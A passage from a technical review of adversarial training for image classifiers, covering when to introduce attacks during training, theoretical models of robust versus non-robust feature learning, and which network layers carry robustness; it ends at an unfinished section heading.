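| Clean epochs | Increase to full budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
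|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | immediate | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | gradual, until epoch 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | immediate | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | gradual, until epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | immediate | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | gradual, until epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | immediate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 25 | gradual, until epoch 37 | 84.0% | 39.5% |

Introducing full-strength attacks at epoch 12 or 25 did more damage than introducing them in the first epoch. Accuracy dropped to chance and never recovered, although the network had already learned the classes. Increasing attack strength gradually after the same clean phase avoided the collapse. In this setting, the danger comes from a sudden jump to attacks that the network's features can't withstand, which can happen at any point in training.

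The result contrasts with delayed adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where networks recovered from equally sudden switches at epoch 100 or later. The difference may be due to the data, since those networks had only ten classes to learn and many more images of each, or to the learning rate. Jeddi and colleagues kept the learning rate low when they introduced attacks to a network that had finished standard training, and their networks became robust within ten epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test whether temporarily lowering the learning rate can prevent the collapse when training jumps to the full budget at epoch 12.

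## Whether networks must learn non-robust features first

The case for using adversarial examples early in training depends partly on the order in which a network learns its features. If every network learns non-robust features first, even under attack, adversarial examples do little for robustness in the first epochs. But they may matter a great deal then if the start of training determines which features the network keeps. Researchers have shown mathematically, for two-layer networks on artificial data, that the order depends on the data, the attack and the starting weights.

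### A model with two kinds of patch

The most detailed analysis comes from Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. In their model, an image consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Every class i has a robust feature uᵢ and a non-robust feature vᵢ. All these features have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each patch of an image from class y contains one of that class's two features:

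$$x_p=\alpha\,u_y+\text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta\,v_y+\text{noise}$$

The robust strength α is much larger than the perturbation budget ε, and the non-robust strength β is smaller than ε. An attacker can therefore erase a non-robust feature but only weaken a robust one. Robust patches, such as those showing a cat's ears, are rare, while non-robust patches, such as those with faint traces of fur, are common.

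The network has one layer of units that scan every patch, and it adds up their outputs to get a score for each class. The units use a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, grows with the cube of small positive inputs, and becomes a straight line for larger ones. During training, the weights of unit r for class i stay close to

$$w_{i,r}\approx A_{i,r}\,u_i+B_{i,r}\,v_i$$

The coefficients A and B measure how much of the robust and non-robust features, respectively, the unit has learned. A network with only the A part or only the B part can fit the clean training data almost perfectly, but only the first is robust. The faster-growing coefficient determines which of the two networks training reaches.

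### Why standard training favours the non-robust feature

Early in standard training, each update changes the two coefficients of a unit by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta A\propto A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^3$$

The cubes arise because the activation's slope at input αA is proportional to α²A², and the patch contributes another factor of α. Li and Li assume that the non-robust sum is much larger than the robust one, so B grows faster.

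Their simulation uses one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Because growth is proportional to the square of the coefficient, the non-robust patches' modest advantage compounds quickly. If A and B both start at 0.01 and these formulas continue to hold, A has only about doubled by the time B has grown a hundredfold. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the gradient of the loss becomes tiny, and A is unlikely to catch up.

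Li and Li prove that the finished network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. An attacker can fool it without knowing its weights by replacing the non-robust feature in each patch with that of another class.

The order in which the network learns the features follows from the assumption about the data. If the robust patch in the simulation had a strength of 3 instead of 2, the robust sum would be 27 and A would grow faster. The theorem therefore shows that networks learn non-robust features first when these features are common enough to make up for being weak. Whether photographs meet this condition has to be tested empirically.

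### The two phases of adversarial training

Adversarial training in this model uses an attack that takes a single gradient step of size η̃ and cuts off any change larger than ε. Such a step removes a fraction of the feature in each patch, and the update for B becomes

$$\Delta B\propto B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^3\Big(1-\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta},\;c\,\tilde\eta\sum_s B_s^3\Big\}\Big)^3$$

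The inner sum runs over all units s of the class, and c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The update for A has the same form, with α in place of β and A in place of B. Both formulas hold until a time T₀, while the units' inputs are still small enough to fall in the cubic part of the activation.

In the first phase, all the coefficients are tiny, so the attack removes almost nothing. Training proceeds much as it would on clean images, and B grows faster than A.

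The second phase begins when the sum of the Bₛ³ reaches roughly 1/η̃. The attack now erases the non-robust feature completely, which it can do because ε is larger than β. The units no longer respond to that feature in the training images, so no gradient strengthens their response to it, and B stops growing.

The robust feature keeps growing because the attack can remove at most a fraction ε/α of it. In the simulation ε is 1.2, and this fraction is 60%. Even then, A grows at 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its speed without an attack. In the theorem α is much larger than ε, so the slowdown is small. A eventually overtakes B, and Li and Li prove that the finished network resists every perturbation within the budget on almost all test images.

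The simulation ran for 1,000 epochs, and the change came at around epoch 150. Before then, the network reached perfect clean test accuracy but had no robust accuracy. Afterwards, B levelled off while A and robust accuracy rose.

### How much depends on the attack

The first phase exists because the attack starts out weak. Its step is proportional to the gradient with respect to the image, which is almost zero when the weights are small. FGSM and PGD avoid this weakness because they use only the sign of the gradient, and Deng and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks work on wide networks even when the weights are random. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack might therefore suppress non-robust features from the first few updates, making the first phase short or absent.

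The model is closer to training with budget warm-up, since the attack gets stronger as the network learns. It is therefore a poor guide to the harm full-strength attacks can do at the start, but it does show that a network can recover after first learning mainly non-robust features.

Li and Li also tested real images. For each image, they searched for a new one that produced the same activations in a reference network. A reference network with standard training yielded images with mainly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained one yielded images with mainly robust features. The table shows how accurately other networks classified the two sets, with the non-robust set first.

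| Dataset | After standard training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.11% / 44.61% | 39.49% / 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.79% / 61.26% | 10.88% / 67.88% |
| SVHN | 73.91% / 65.38% | 35.50% / 77.04% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the non-robust images almost to chance but raised accuracy on the robust images by less than seven points. The standard network had apparently learned many of the robust features too. These figures support the idea that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, but they describe finished networks, so they are not evidence for the order of the two phases.

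In kernel experiments by Tsilivis and Kempe, the features that networks learn fastest on MNIST were mostly robust, which suggests a different order. This doesn't strictly conflict with the patch model result, because the order in that model depends on how common and how strong each feature is.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argued earlier, in *Feature Purification*, that standard training already learns most of each robust feature, and that adversarial training mostly removes a small contaminated part from these learned features.

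Their data come from a sparse coding model, a common simplified description of images. Each input is x = Mz + noise. The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are perpendicular features, and the vector z gives the strength of each. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero. The label is the sign of the sum of these entries weighted by w*.

After clean training, a typical useful neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has weights of roughly this form:

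$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a pure feature, and the sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, which contains a tiny amount of every other feature. In one case they treat in detail, k is d^0.36. Ignoring constants, if there were 10,000 possible features, an input would contain about 28 of them, and each feature in the mixture would have a weight of about 0.003.

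The mixture has little effect on clean inputs, because each input contains only a few features and their small contributions partly cancel. But an attacker can add a little of every feature, with signs chosen so that all the contributions add up. This perturbation changes the mixture's response about √d times as much as a clean input of the same length does, which is 100 times as much for d = 10,000.

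Gradient descent builds up the mixture of features because it follows any direction that correlates with the label, even one that is useless for classification. On average, the label correlates slightly with every feature, so each update adds a little of all of them. This happens even if the neurons start out as pure features, so in this model clean training makes robust features vulnerable again.

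Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training leads to almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Further training on adversarial examples makes the network robust while changing its weights only slightly. For k = d^0.36, the proof uses on the order of d^1.01/η clean updates, where η is the learning rate, but only slightly more than d^0.72/η adversarial updates. Update counts in such proofs are rarely exact, but the shorter second stage is consistent with the ten-epoch fine-tuning of Jeddi and colleagues.

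They also found that most neurons' weights in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two deep image networks, changed direction completely during clean training but only slightly during the adversarial training that followed.

Allen-Zhu and Li's proof starts adversarial training from a clean-trained network because this makes the change in each feature easy to measure. They expect a network trained on adversarial examples from the start to avoid the dense mixtures, instead of learning them and then removing them. Their theory therefore allows adversarial training to begin after clean training, but it gives no reason to think that networks must learn non-robust features first.

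In this theory, the random starting weights have a lasting effect on which neuron learns which feature. A neuron whose initial weights line up slightly better with one feature learns that feature and keeps it. But if the network is wide enough, every feature has at least one such neuron, so the network still learns them all.

### No robust network close to the start

Other results show that a network can't become robust without moving away from its starting weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) examines lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network barely change. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons, d inputs and images scaled to length one. A network counts as lazy if no neuron's weights have moved further than C₀/√m from their starting point, where C₀ is a constant.

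With high probability, every network in this region provably misclassifies at least 90% of images when an attacker can make a change of length about 1/√d to each image, up to logarithmic factors. A single gradient step is enough to find such a change. The result holds for any training method, including adversarial training.

At the random starting weights, the output for an image is about 1 in size, because the random contributions mostly cancel. But the gradient of the output with respect to the image has length about √d. Moving the image by about 1/√d along this gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, enough to reverse its sign. Within the lazy region, the weights don't move far enough to change the output's size or the gradient's length much.

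Wang, Mianjy and colleagues suggest that no robust network exists near the starting weights, which contradicts an assumption in some earlier theory. Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of wide networks converges near the starting weights if a robust network exists there. The two settings differ in some details, however.

They also tested how far the weights have to move. They trained networks on PGD-perturbed images of the MNIST digits 0 and 1, and after each update they pulled any neuron that had moved more than a distance V from its starting point back to that distance. With 784 inputs and a perturbation length of 0.2, robust accuracy was zero for small V and jumped to nearly 100% once V exceeded about 25/√m.

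For a network with 1,000 neurons, that threshold is 0.79. Each neuron's initial weight vector has a length of about 28, so a change of about 3% was enough to reach it. The proof, however, requires almost nine million neurons for this number of inputs.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on their data, no classifier built on the tangent features of the random starting weights does better than guessing under attacks that an adversarially trained network can withstand. This matches the failure of random features in Loo and colleagues' experiments.

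Together these results explain why time on the initial plateau is wasted. When large attacks keep a network near its starting weights, it has little chance of becoming robust there. It may still become robust after it leaves, and the results don't show that it must leave by a particular point in training.

### Neurons that choose a direction early

The best theoretical argument that early training determines which features a network learns comes from networks with very small initial weights. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes how the neurons in such networks first turn towards particular directions in the data while their weights stay small. The weights grow and the loss falls only after the neurons have settled on these directions.

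In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) examined what this means for robustness. Their data has two classes, each containing several subclasses, as when a network sorts digits into even and odd. There are K subclasses in total. Their centres are perpendicular unit vectors, and the images in each subclass lie close to its centre.

A neuron can align with the average of its class or with the centre of a single subclass. Both lead to high clean accuracy. But with K subclasses, a network built from class averages fails once perturbations exceed a length of about 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 subclasses. A network built from subclass centres can withstand perturbations of length up to about 0.71, however many subclasses there are. Class averages are vulnerable, like dense mixtures, because an attacker can shift an image slightly along all the subclass directions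 at once.

Which direction a neuron takes depends on its activation function. Min and Vidal compared the ordinary ReLU with a variant called pReLU:

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

For an input of length one, this is the ReLU output multiplied by cos^{p−1} of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 1, it is the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, an input at an angle of 60 degrees produces a quarter of the ReLU output, so each neuron responds mainly to inputs close to the direction of its weights.

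Suppose a neuron points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), where the two coordinates are measured along the centres of two subclasses in the same class. With p = 1, both centres pull on it equally, so it turns towards the direction of their average, (0.71, 0.71). With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, and the neuron turns towards the first centre. As it gets closer, the first pull becomes stronger.

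Min and Vidal proved the robustness limits for idealised networks that have exactly these directions. They proved only part of the alignment process during training, on a simplified dataset, and conjectured the rest. Their simulations with ten subclasses agreed with the conjecture. They also ran a more realistic test, in which networks with ordinary starting weights classified MNIST digits as even or odd. Networks with larger p were also more robust in this test, but their neurons did not learn individual digits, so early alignment with subclasses can't explain that gain.

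### What the labels change

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a closely related setting, where only the first layer is trained. Under gradient descent, every neuron learns a nearly equal mixture of its class's subclass centres, and the trained network is vulnerable even though a far more robust one exists. The proof assumes that the input dimension is at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of subclasses. In simulations, the same averaging appeared with ten subclasses and an input dimension of only 3,072.

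They then changed only the training labels, so that each named the subclass instead of the class. With these labels, standard training with the ordinary ReLU led each neuron to a single subclass centre. The resulting classifier was as robust as possible, up to a constant factor, without training on any adversarial examples. This is a counterexample to the idea that networks always learn non-robust features first.

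On CIFAR-10, Li, Pan and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise all ten classes with others trained to separate two groups of five. When both were tested on separating the two groups under attack, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust. But finer labels are far from a full defence on real images, since standard CIFAR-10 networks train with all ten and still aren't robust.

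These results also suggest how far later adversarial training would have to change the weights. Purification needs only small corrections. But if a class has six subclasses, neurons aligned with the class average would have to turn about 66 degrees to reach a subclass centre. Starting with clean training should therefore do little harm on data like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, but might do more on data with many hidden subclasses. Neither Min and Vidal nor Li, Pan and colleagues analysed adversarial training, so it remains unknown whether attacks during the alignment phase would change the neurons' directions, or how quickly later attacks could correct them.

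### Starting weights and the number of epochs

The size of the starting weights may also affect robustness directly. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived a bound on how far a perturbation of size ε can move a network's output after t epochs of standard training:

$$\gamma=\varepsilon\prod_{i}\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big)$$

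The product runs over the layers. W₀ is a layer's initial weight matrix, W_* is the weight matrix that training converges to, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A larger γ allows more vulnerability.

The bound follows from two facts. Each layer increases a perturbation by at most a factor of the norm of its weights, so the product of the norms limits the perturbation's effect on the output. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is not too large, each gradient step can at most double the distance between the current weights and W_*, so t steps give the factor 2ᵗ.

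That factor makes the bound very loose. After 100 epochs it is about 10³⁰ for every layer, although training that converges moves the weights closer to W_*. Ennadir and colleagues give a sharper version in which a small learning rate makes the growth roughly linear in t. They also show that the influence of the starting weights shrinks at every step if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Deep networks don't have such a loss, so the theory doesn't establish whether the influence of their starting weights grows or shrinks.

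The experiments are more informative. Most used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items. On Cora and CiteSeer, where the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations, the attacker could add or delete links amounting to 10% to 40% of the total. Accuracy under attack rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising until it levelled off. Larger starting weights made the attacks more successful, with differences of 5 to 15 percentage points when the attacker could add or delete more links.

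The effect was even greater in an ordinary network after standard training on MNIST. Different ways of choosing the starting weights led to similar clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack differed by around 60 points at a budget of 0.1. Ennadir and colleagues did not test adversarial training, which penalises the resulting weaknesses and might remove most of the difference.

### What carries over to deep networks

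The claim with the most support in deep networks is that standard training learns much of what a robust network needs. Allen-Zhu and Li's neuron comparisons suggest this, as do experiments in which networks became robust after a long initial period of training on clean data. The requirement that weights move away from their starting values probably applies to deep networks too, but it is very easy to meet, since ordinary training changes the weights of most networks substantially.

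Networks do not always learn non-robust features first. Two-layer networks do so on some data but learn robust features first on other data, and changing the labels or activation function can reverse the order. Deep networks are more complicated because the features available to later layers change as the earlier layers learn.

The alignment results may also depend on unusually small starting weights. In their main simulation, Min and Vidal used initial weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, whereas a common rule for a layer with 1,000 inputs gives about 0.045. With larger weights, the network's output changes noticeably while the neurons are still changing direction, so there may be no separate alignment phase. Batch normalisation also changes the role of weight size, because scaling all the weights that feed into a normalisation layer by the same factor barely changes its output.

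The timing of the two phases doesn't correspond to epochs of ordinary training either. In Li and Li's simulation, the change at around epoch 150 depends on the attack's step size of 1,000. A larger step would erase the non-robust feature at a smaller value of B, so the second phase would begin sooner.

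## First epochs or first layers: where robustness sits in the network

Most experiments on a network's layers start from networks that have finished training, so they can show which layers robustness depends on, but not when those layers became robust. People often cite experiments on the early layers as evidence about the first epochs, even though the layers nearest the input keep training until the last update and could become robust at any time.

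### Retraining part of a finished network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules. They trained a whole network on either clean or adversarial images, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them on the other kind of image while keeping the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10 they trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 200 steps.

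Adversarially retraining the early modules of a standard network made it robust, while retraining only the later modules did not. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images eliminated its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. When the number of retrained layers in a ResNet-18 was increased one at a time, the first layer made the largest difference, but robustness kept rising until about seven layers had been retrained.

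The middle modules mattered more on ImageNet and Imagenette than on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest this is partly because objects cover more pixels in the larger images of these two datasets, so the network has to combine information over a wider area to recognise them.

They also borrowed a test from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), which resets one layer of a trained network and measures its accuracy without retraining. Resetting an early layer of a standard ResNet-50 tended to make the network more robust, though it usually hurt clean accuracy. This suggests that the early layers become vulnerable through standard training.

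Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. Later experiments support only part of this.

### Later layers can compensate

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, used a similar method. They trained a whole network on clean or adversarial CIFAR-10 images, froze the layers on one side of a boundary, and then reset and retrained the layers on the other side. They published the accuracy for every possible boundary. For adversarial training they used PGD-10, and they tested with 100 steps, both at 8/255.

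The ResNet has one initial layer followed by four groups of layers. The table shows its robust accuracy for three positions of the boundary. With adversarial training throughout, its robust accuracy was 48.38%.

| Frozen after the first stage | Retrained in the second stage | Boundary after group 1 | After group 2 | After group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early layers, standard | later layers, adversarial | 43.10% | 17.45% | did not learn |
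| early layers, adversarial | later layers, standard | 1.43% | 12.47% | 29.34% |
| later layers, standard | early layers, adversarial | 13.58% | 29.83% | 45.81% |
| later layers, adversarial | early layers, standard | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.05% |

A network with standard early layers and adversarially trained later layers can reach 43.10% robust accuracy if the later layers are trained last, but only 0.21% if the early layers are. In the first case, the later layers are trained on attacks against the whole network, so they can learn to tolerate the perturbations that the frozen early layers pass on. When the early layers are trained last, they are trained on clean images, which doesn't teach them to suppress perturbations that the frozen later layers can't handle.

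In a control run where the frozen early layers had adversarial training instead, the network reached 47.53%, only 4.4 points above the 43.10% it reached with five standard-trained layers. The loss grew to about 30 points when the frozen standard-trained layers extended through group 2, and when they extended through group 3, accuracy was no better than chance. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation had grown too large by that depth for later layers to learn from their inputs. Their VGG network did worse with fewer standard-trained layers frozen, reaching 33.45% with two and failing to learn with four.

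These failures depend on freezing layers. In delayed adversarial training, every layer can still change after the switch, and Li and colleagues' networks lost only about 1.5 points after 100 clean epochs. Their early layers probably changed after the switch, because a network with many layers frozen after standard training can't become robust. So a network may need robust early layers but not adversarial examples in its first epochs.

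*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* provides more evidence that adversarially training only the first layers is not enough. The researchers started with a ResNet-18 that had received standard training and retrained selected blocks on adversarial images. Retraining only the first block lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Retraining the second and third blocks while the first and last kept their standard weights gave the best results, beating adversarial training of the whole network on both measures. Fine-tuning the blocks without resetting them first produced the same pattern.

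When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially trained only the initial layer and first group of their ResNet in the second stage, it also did badly, with 16.98% clean and 13.58% robust accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel's better results may come partly from using an equal mix of clean and adversarial images during adversarial retraining.

The last blocks seem to matter more for robust overfitting. In the *Conserve-Update-Revise* experiments, networks overfitted when only their last two blocks trained on adversarial images. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) found that resetting weights in the last two blocks during training reduces this overfitting. Its explanation is that later layers can memorise more of the training data, while earlier layers hold more general features.

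### Loss, accuracy and single layers

Bakiskan and colleagues conclude, mainly from the effect on loss, that the early layers matter most for robustness. A network with robust layers through group 1 and standard layers after it had an accuracy of only 1.43%, but its average loss on attacked images was 19.8, compared with 38.1 for a fully standard network. They argue that accuracy doesn't capture this improvement, because an image counts as misclassified whether the network gives the right label a probability of 49% or 1%.

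The loss is not a much better measure than accuracy here. A loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of about three in a billion for the right label. The loss also depends on the overall size of the output scores, so part of the improvement could come from lower confidence in the same wrong answers.

Retraining single layers of the robust ResNet on clean images gives clearer evidence, because accuracy stays well above zero. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained the first layer, robust accuracy fell from 48.38% to 14.09%. Retraining the last convolutional layer lowered it to 39.17%, and retraining the final linear layer lowered it to 45.05%. Among VGG's early layers, the second mattered most, and retraining it lowered robust accuracy to 2.14%.

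One unsuitable early layer can ruin a robust network, but adversarially retraining one layer of a standard ResNet never produced more than 9.71% robust accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

Other interventions also have their largest effects near the input. *DeepProv* (2025) describes a method for repairing trained networks, in which repairs to a single layer, typically an early one, accounted for about 85% of the total improvement under attack. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), adding noise to a small network's activations protected it best against a gradient-based attack when the noise was in the first or second layer. This result is weaker evidence, because noise can also hide the gradients that such an attack needs.

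### How a perturbation grows

To see why early layers matter, Bakiskan and colleagues followed the perturbation through the network. For each layer l they computed the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l=\frac{\|f_l(x)-f_l(x+e)\|_p}{\|f_l(x)\|_p}$$

Here f_l(x) is the layer's output for the clean image x, and e is the perturbation. If the clean output has length 10 and the attack changes it by a vector of length 2, the ratio is 0.2. Dividing by the length of the clean output makes layers of different sizes comparable.

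The ratio rose steeply from layer to layer in the standard network but stayed low in the adversarially trained one. The gap between them opened quickly in the early layers and then widened more slowly. Bakiskan and colleagues infer that a network has to weaken a perturbation in its early layers, before it grows out of control.

Growth alone doesn't explain why a layer's position matters. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies the ratio by 1.5, for a total factor of about 58. If one layer halves the ratio instead, the total factor falls by two thirds, wherever that layer sits. Early layers can matter more only if a large perturbation also does something that later layers can't undo.

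Siddiqui and Breuel found a possible reason. They took a ResNet-50's activations at random positions in clean and attacked images and plotted them in two dimensions. In a standard network, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. The attack produced combinations of features that clean images rarely produce, so later layers trained on clean images never learned to handle them. After adversarial training, the two sets matched closely at every depth.

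### What robust first layers compute

In the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the first layer is simple enough to read directly. After adversarial training, the network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image. Together with the ReLU and a constant, it computes

$$\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel x. This is a thresholding filter, which outputs zero for every pixel darker than β/α.

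With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at zero. Darkening a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2, which is still positive. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so thresholding removes much of the perturbation and keeps the shape of the digit.

Mądry and colleagues also built such thresholding features into networks by hand and trained them without adversarial examples. PGD fooled these networks on every test image. Thresholding is therefore only part of how the adversarially trained network became robust, and its later layers must also have learned something from adversarial training.

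Photographs contain many intermediate brightness levels, so thresholding can protect only parts of them. Even so, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, found similar filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench, spanning 13 architectures, with standard networks of the same architectures. The robust networks contain about 616 million 3 × 3 filters.

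To compare the filters, the researchers rescaled each one and expressed it as a mixture of nine basic patterns. They then measured how much the distribution of these mixtures differed between robust and standard networks. In the CIFAR networks, the differences were largest in the first layer and in the last fifth of the network. The peak in the first layer disappeared when they included filters from the second.

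Many first-layer filters in the robust networks take a weighted sum of a pixel's three colour values and largely ignore its neighbours. Such a filter can act as a threshold when followed by a ReLU. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the activations for a clean image of a cat and its attacked version, and found that these filters had removed the perturbation from whole regions, such as the cat or the background.

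The networks also differed in their deepest layers, where the filters of standard networks were mostly alike and resembled a simple blur, while those of robust networks were more varied. This suggests that adversarial training changes more than how a network extracts simple features. But a large difference in the filters does not show how much those layers contribute to robustness, because a standard network may leave much of its capacity unused on an easy dataset.

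The overall difference also varied between datasets: on Gavrikov and Keuper's scale, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust, and the study left out the larger filters in their first layers. The thresholding result therefore applies only to the CIFAR networks. All 71 networks had finished training, so the study does not show when the thresholding filters formed.

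### Retraining the last layers on clean images

Another test measures how much of a robust network can be retrained with standard training before its robustness disappears. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, started with a robust WideResNet that had 45.84% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. They divided it into 17 blocks, reset the last k, and trained only those k blocks on clean images for 20,000 updates.

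Retraining only the last few blocks preserved robustness, and retraining just the last two raised it slightly. Robustness dropped suddenly as retraining extended to more blocks. The same happened on CIFAR-100. In the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues, robustness also fell, from 45.05% when only the final layer had standard training to 29.34% when the whole last group did.

A robust network's features can transfer some robustness to a new task. Shafahi and colleagues took a robust CIFAR-100 network, froze all but its final layer, and trained that layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy. The same procedure with a standard network gave 83.05% and 0.00%.

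They then let all the layers change, but penalized moving the last hidden layer's activations away from those of the robust network. With a strong penalty, the network kept 17.55% robust accuracy and its clean accuracy rose to 77.73%. With almost no penalty, clean accuracy reached 89.07% but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. Robust features are therefore useful to later layers trained without attacks, but standard training destroys those features if it can change them freely.

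Shafahi and colleagues also placed five new hidden layers on top of frozen features from a standard ImageNet network. The resulting network seemed to have 6.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to zero. The new layers had fitted the data so well that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanished. When the features came from a robust network instead, the new network stayed robust under the Carlini–Wagner attack too.

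If a network stays robust after its last layers are retrained, its earlier layers hold much of that robustness. But those earlier layers had been through a full adversarial training run, so the result doesn't show when they became robust. Repeating the experiment with a network from epoch 10 would give some evidence about that.

### A collapse that begins in the first layers

In catastrophic overfitting, the early layers change well after training has begun. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against single-step attacks with a large budget of 16/255. They measured each layer's sensitivity by making small random changes to its weights and recording how much the loss changed.

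When robustness peaked, the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most distorted. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input, had nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call pseudo-robust shortcuts, in which a few large weights in the early layers let the network resist single-step attacks without becoming robust to stronger ones. To test this, they deleted the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect, and deleting large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect than deleting them from the first five.

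A robust accuracy of 2.65% is still very low, so the deletion mostly shows where the shortcut is. The remedy Lin and colleagues derived from it is more useful. They perturb the weights during training, most strongly in the first layers, and this prevents the collapse.

The early layers in this experiment were stable and then changed within a short time, after the network had already become robust. So their importance doesn't mean that they settle in the first epochs.

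### Early layers early in training

Yang and colleagues studied both the early layers and the first epochs, but they tested natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, rather than adversarial attacks. They found that in standard training, a network's early layers withstand these corruptions best near the start and then get worse.

In one study of a ResNet-18, the CKA similarity between activations on clean and corrupted images declined in the first layers during training, and more steeply for severe corruptions. In deeper layers it rose and fell without a clear trend. The early layers' weights also kept changing direction for a long time before settling, which makes it less likely that these layers reach their final form in the first few epochs.

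Yang and colleagues then tried to preserve the early state by freezing the early layers partway through training (Early-Phase Stabilization) or by rewinding them to a saved state (Asymmetric Weight Reversion). In the main experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet test images.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
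| Standard | 39.2% |
| Early-Phase Stabilization | 42.5% |
| Asymmetric Weight Reversion | 43.1% |
| Asymmetric Weight Reversion with an improved training recipe | 46.5% |

The gains varied between architectures. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, freezing lowered the average corruption error score from 88.0 to 77.2 for a WideResNet-50, but only from 94.2 to 92.6 for a MobileNetV2. The methods can also reduce clean accuracy. When freezing was combined with AutoAugment, a data augmentation method, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.4% to 74.3%.

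*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also links corruption robustness to the early layers. It found that the share of features that stay stable under corruption shrinks sharply with depth. But it compares layers and doesn't test whether the first epochs matter.

### Whether the first epochs caused the gain

One of Yang and colleagues' tests casts doubt on their explanation. They froze the early layers of a ResNet-18 at various epochs from 0 to 40. Every choice did better than standard training, though later freezes did slightly worse than earlier ones. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the early layers at their random starting weights. Rewinding worked about equally well with saved weights from any epoch between 0 and 30, including the random weights at epoch 0.

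So the gain doesn't require the early layers to learn robust features in the first epochs. A simpler explanation is that standard training gradually fits these layers to fine details of clean images, and that freezing or rewinding them limits this. That would also explain why resetting an early layer made a standard network more robust to attacks in Siddiqui and Breuel's test.

The CKA results are also inconclusive. A layer with random filters can already give similar activations for an image and its corrupted version, so a high similarity at the start may have nothing to do with learning. CKA is also biased upwards in early layers.

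### What the experiment would have to show under attack

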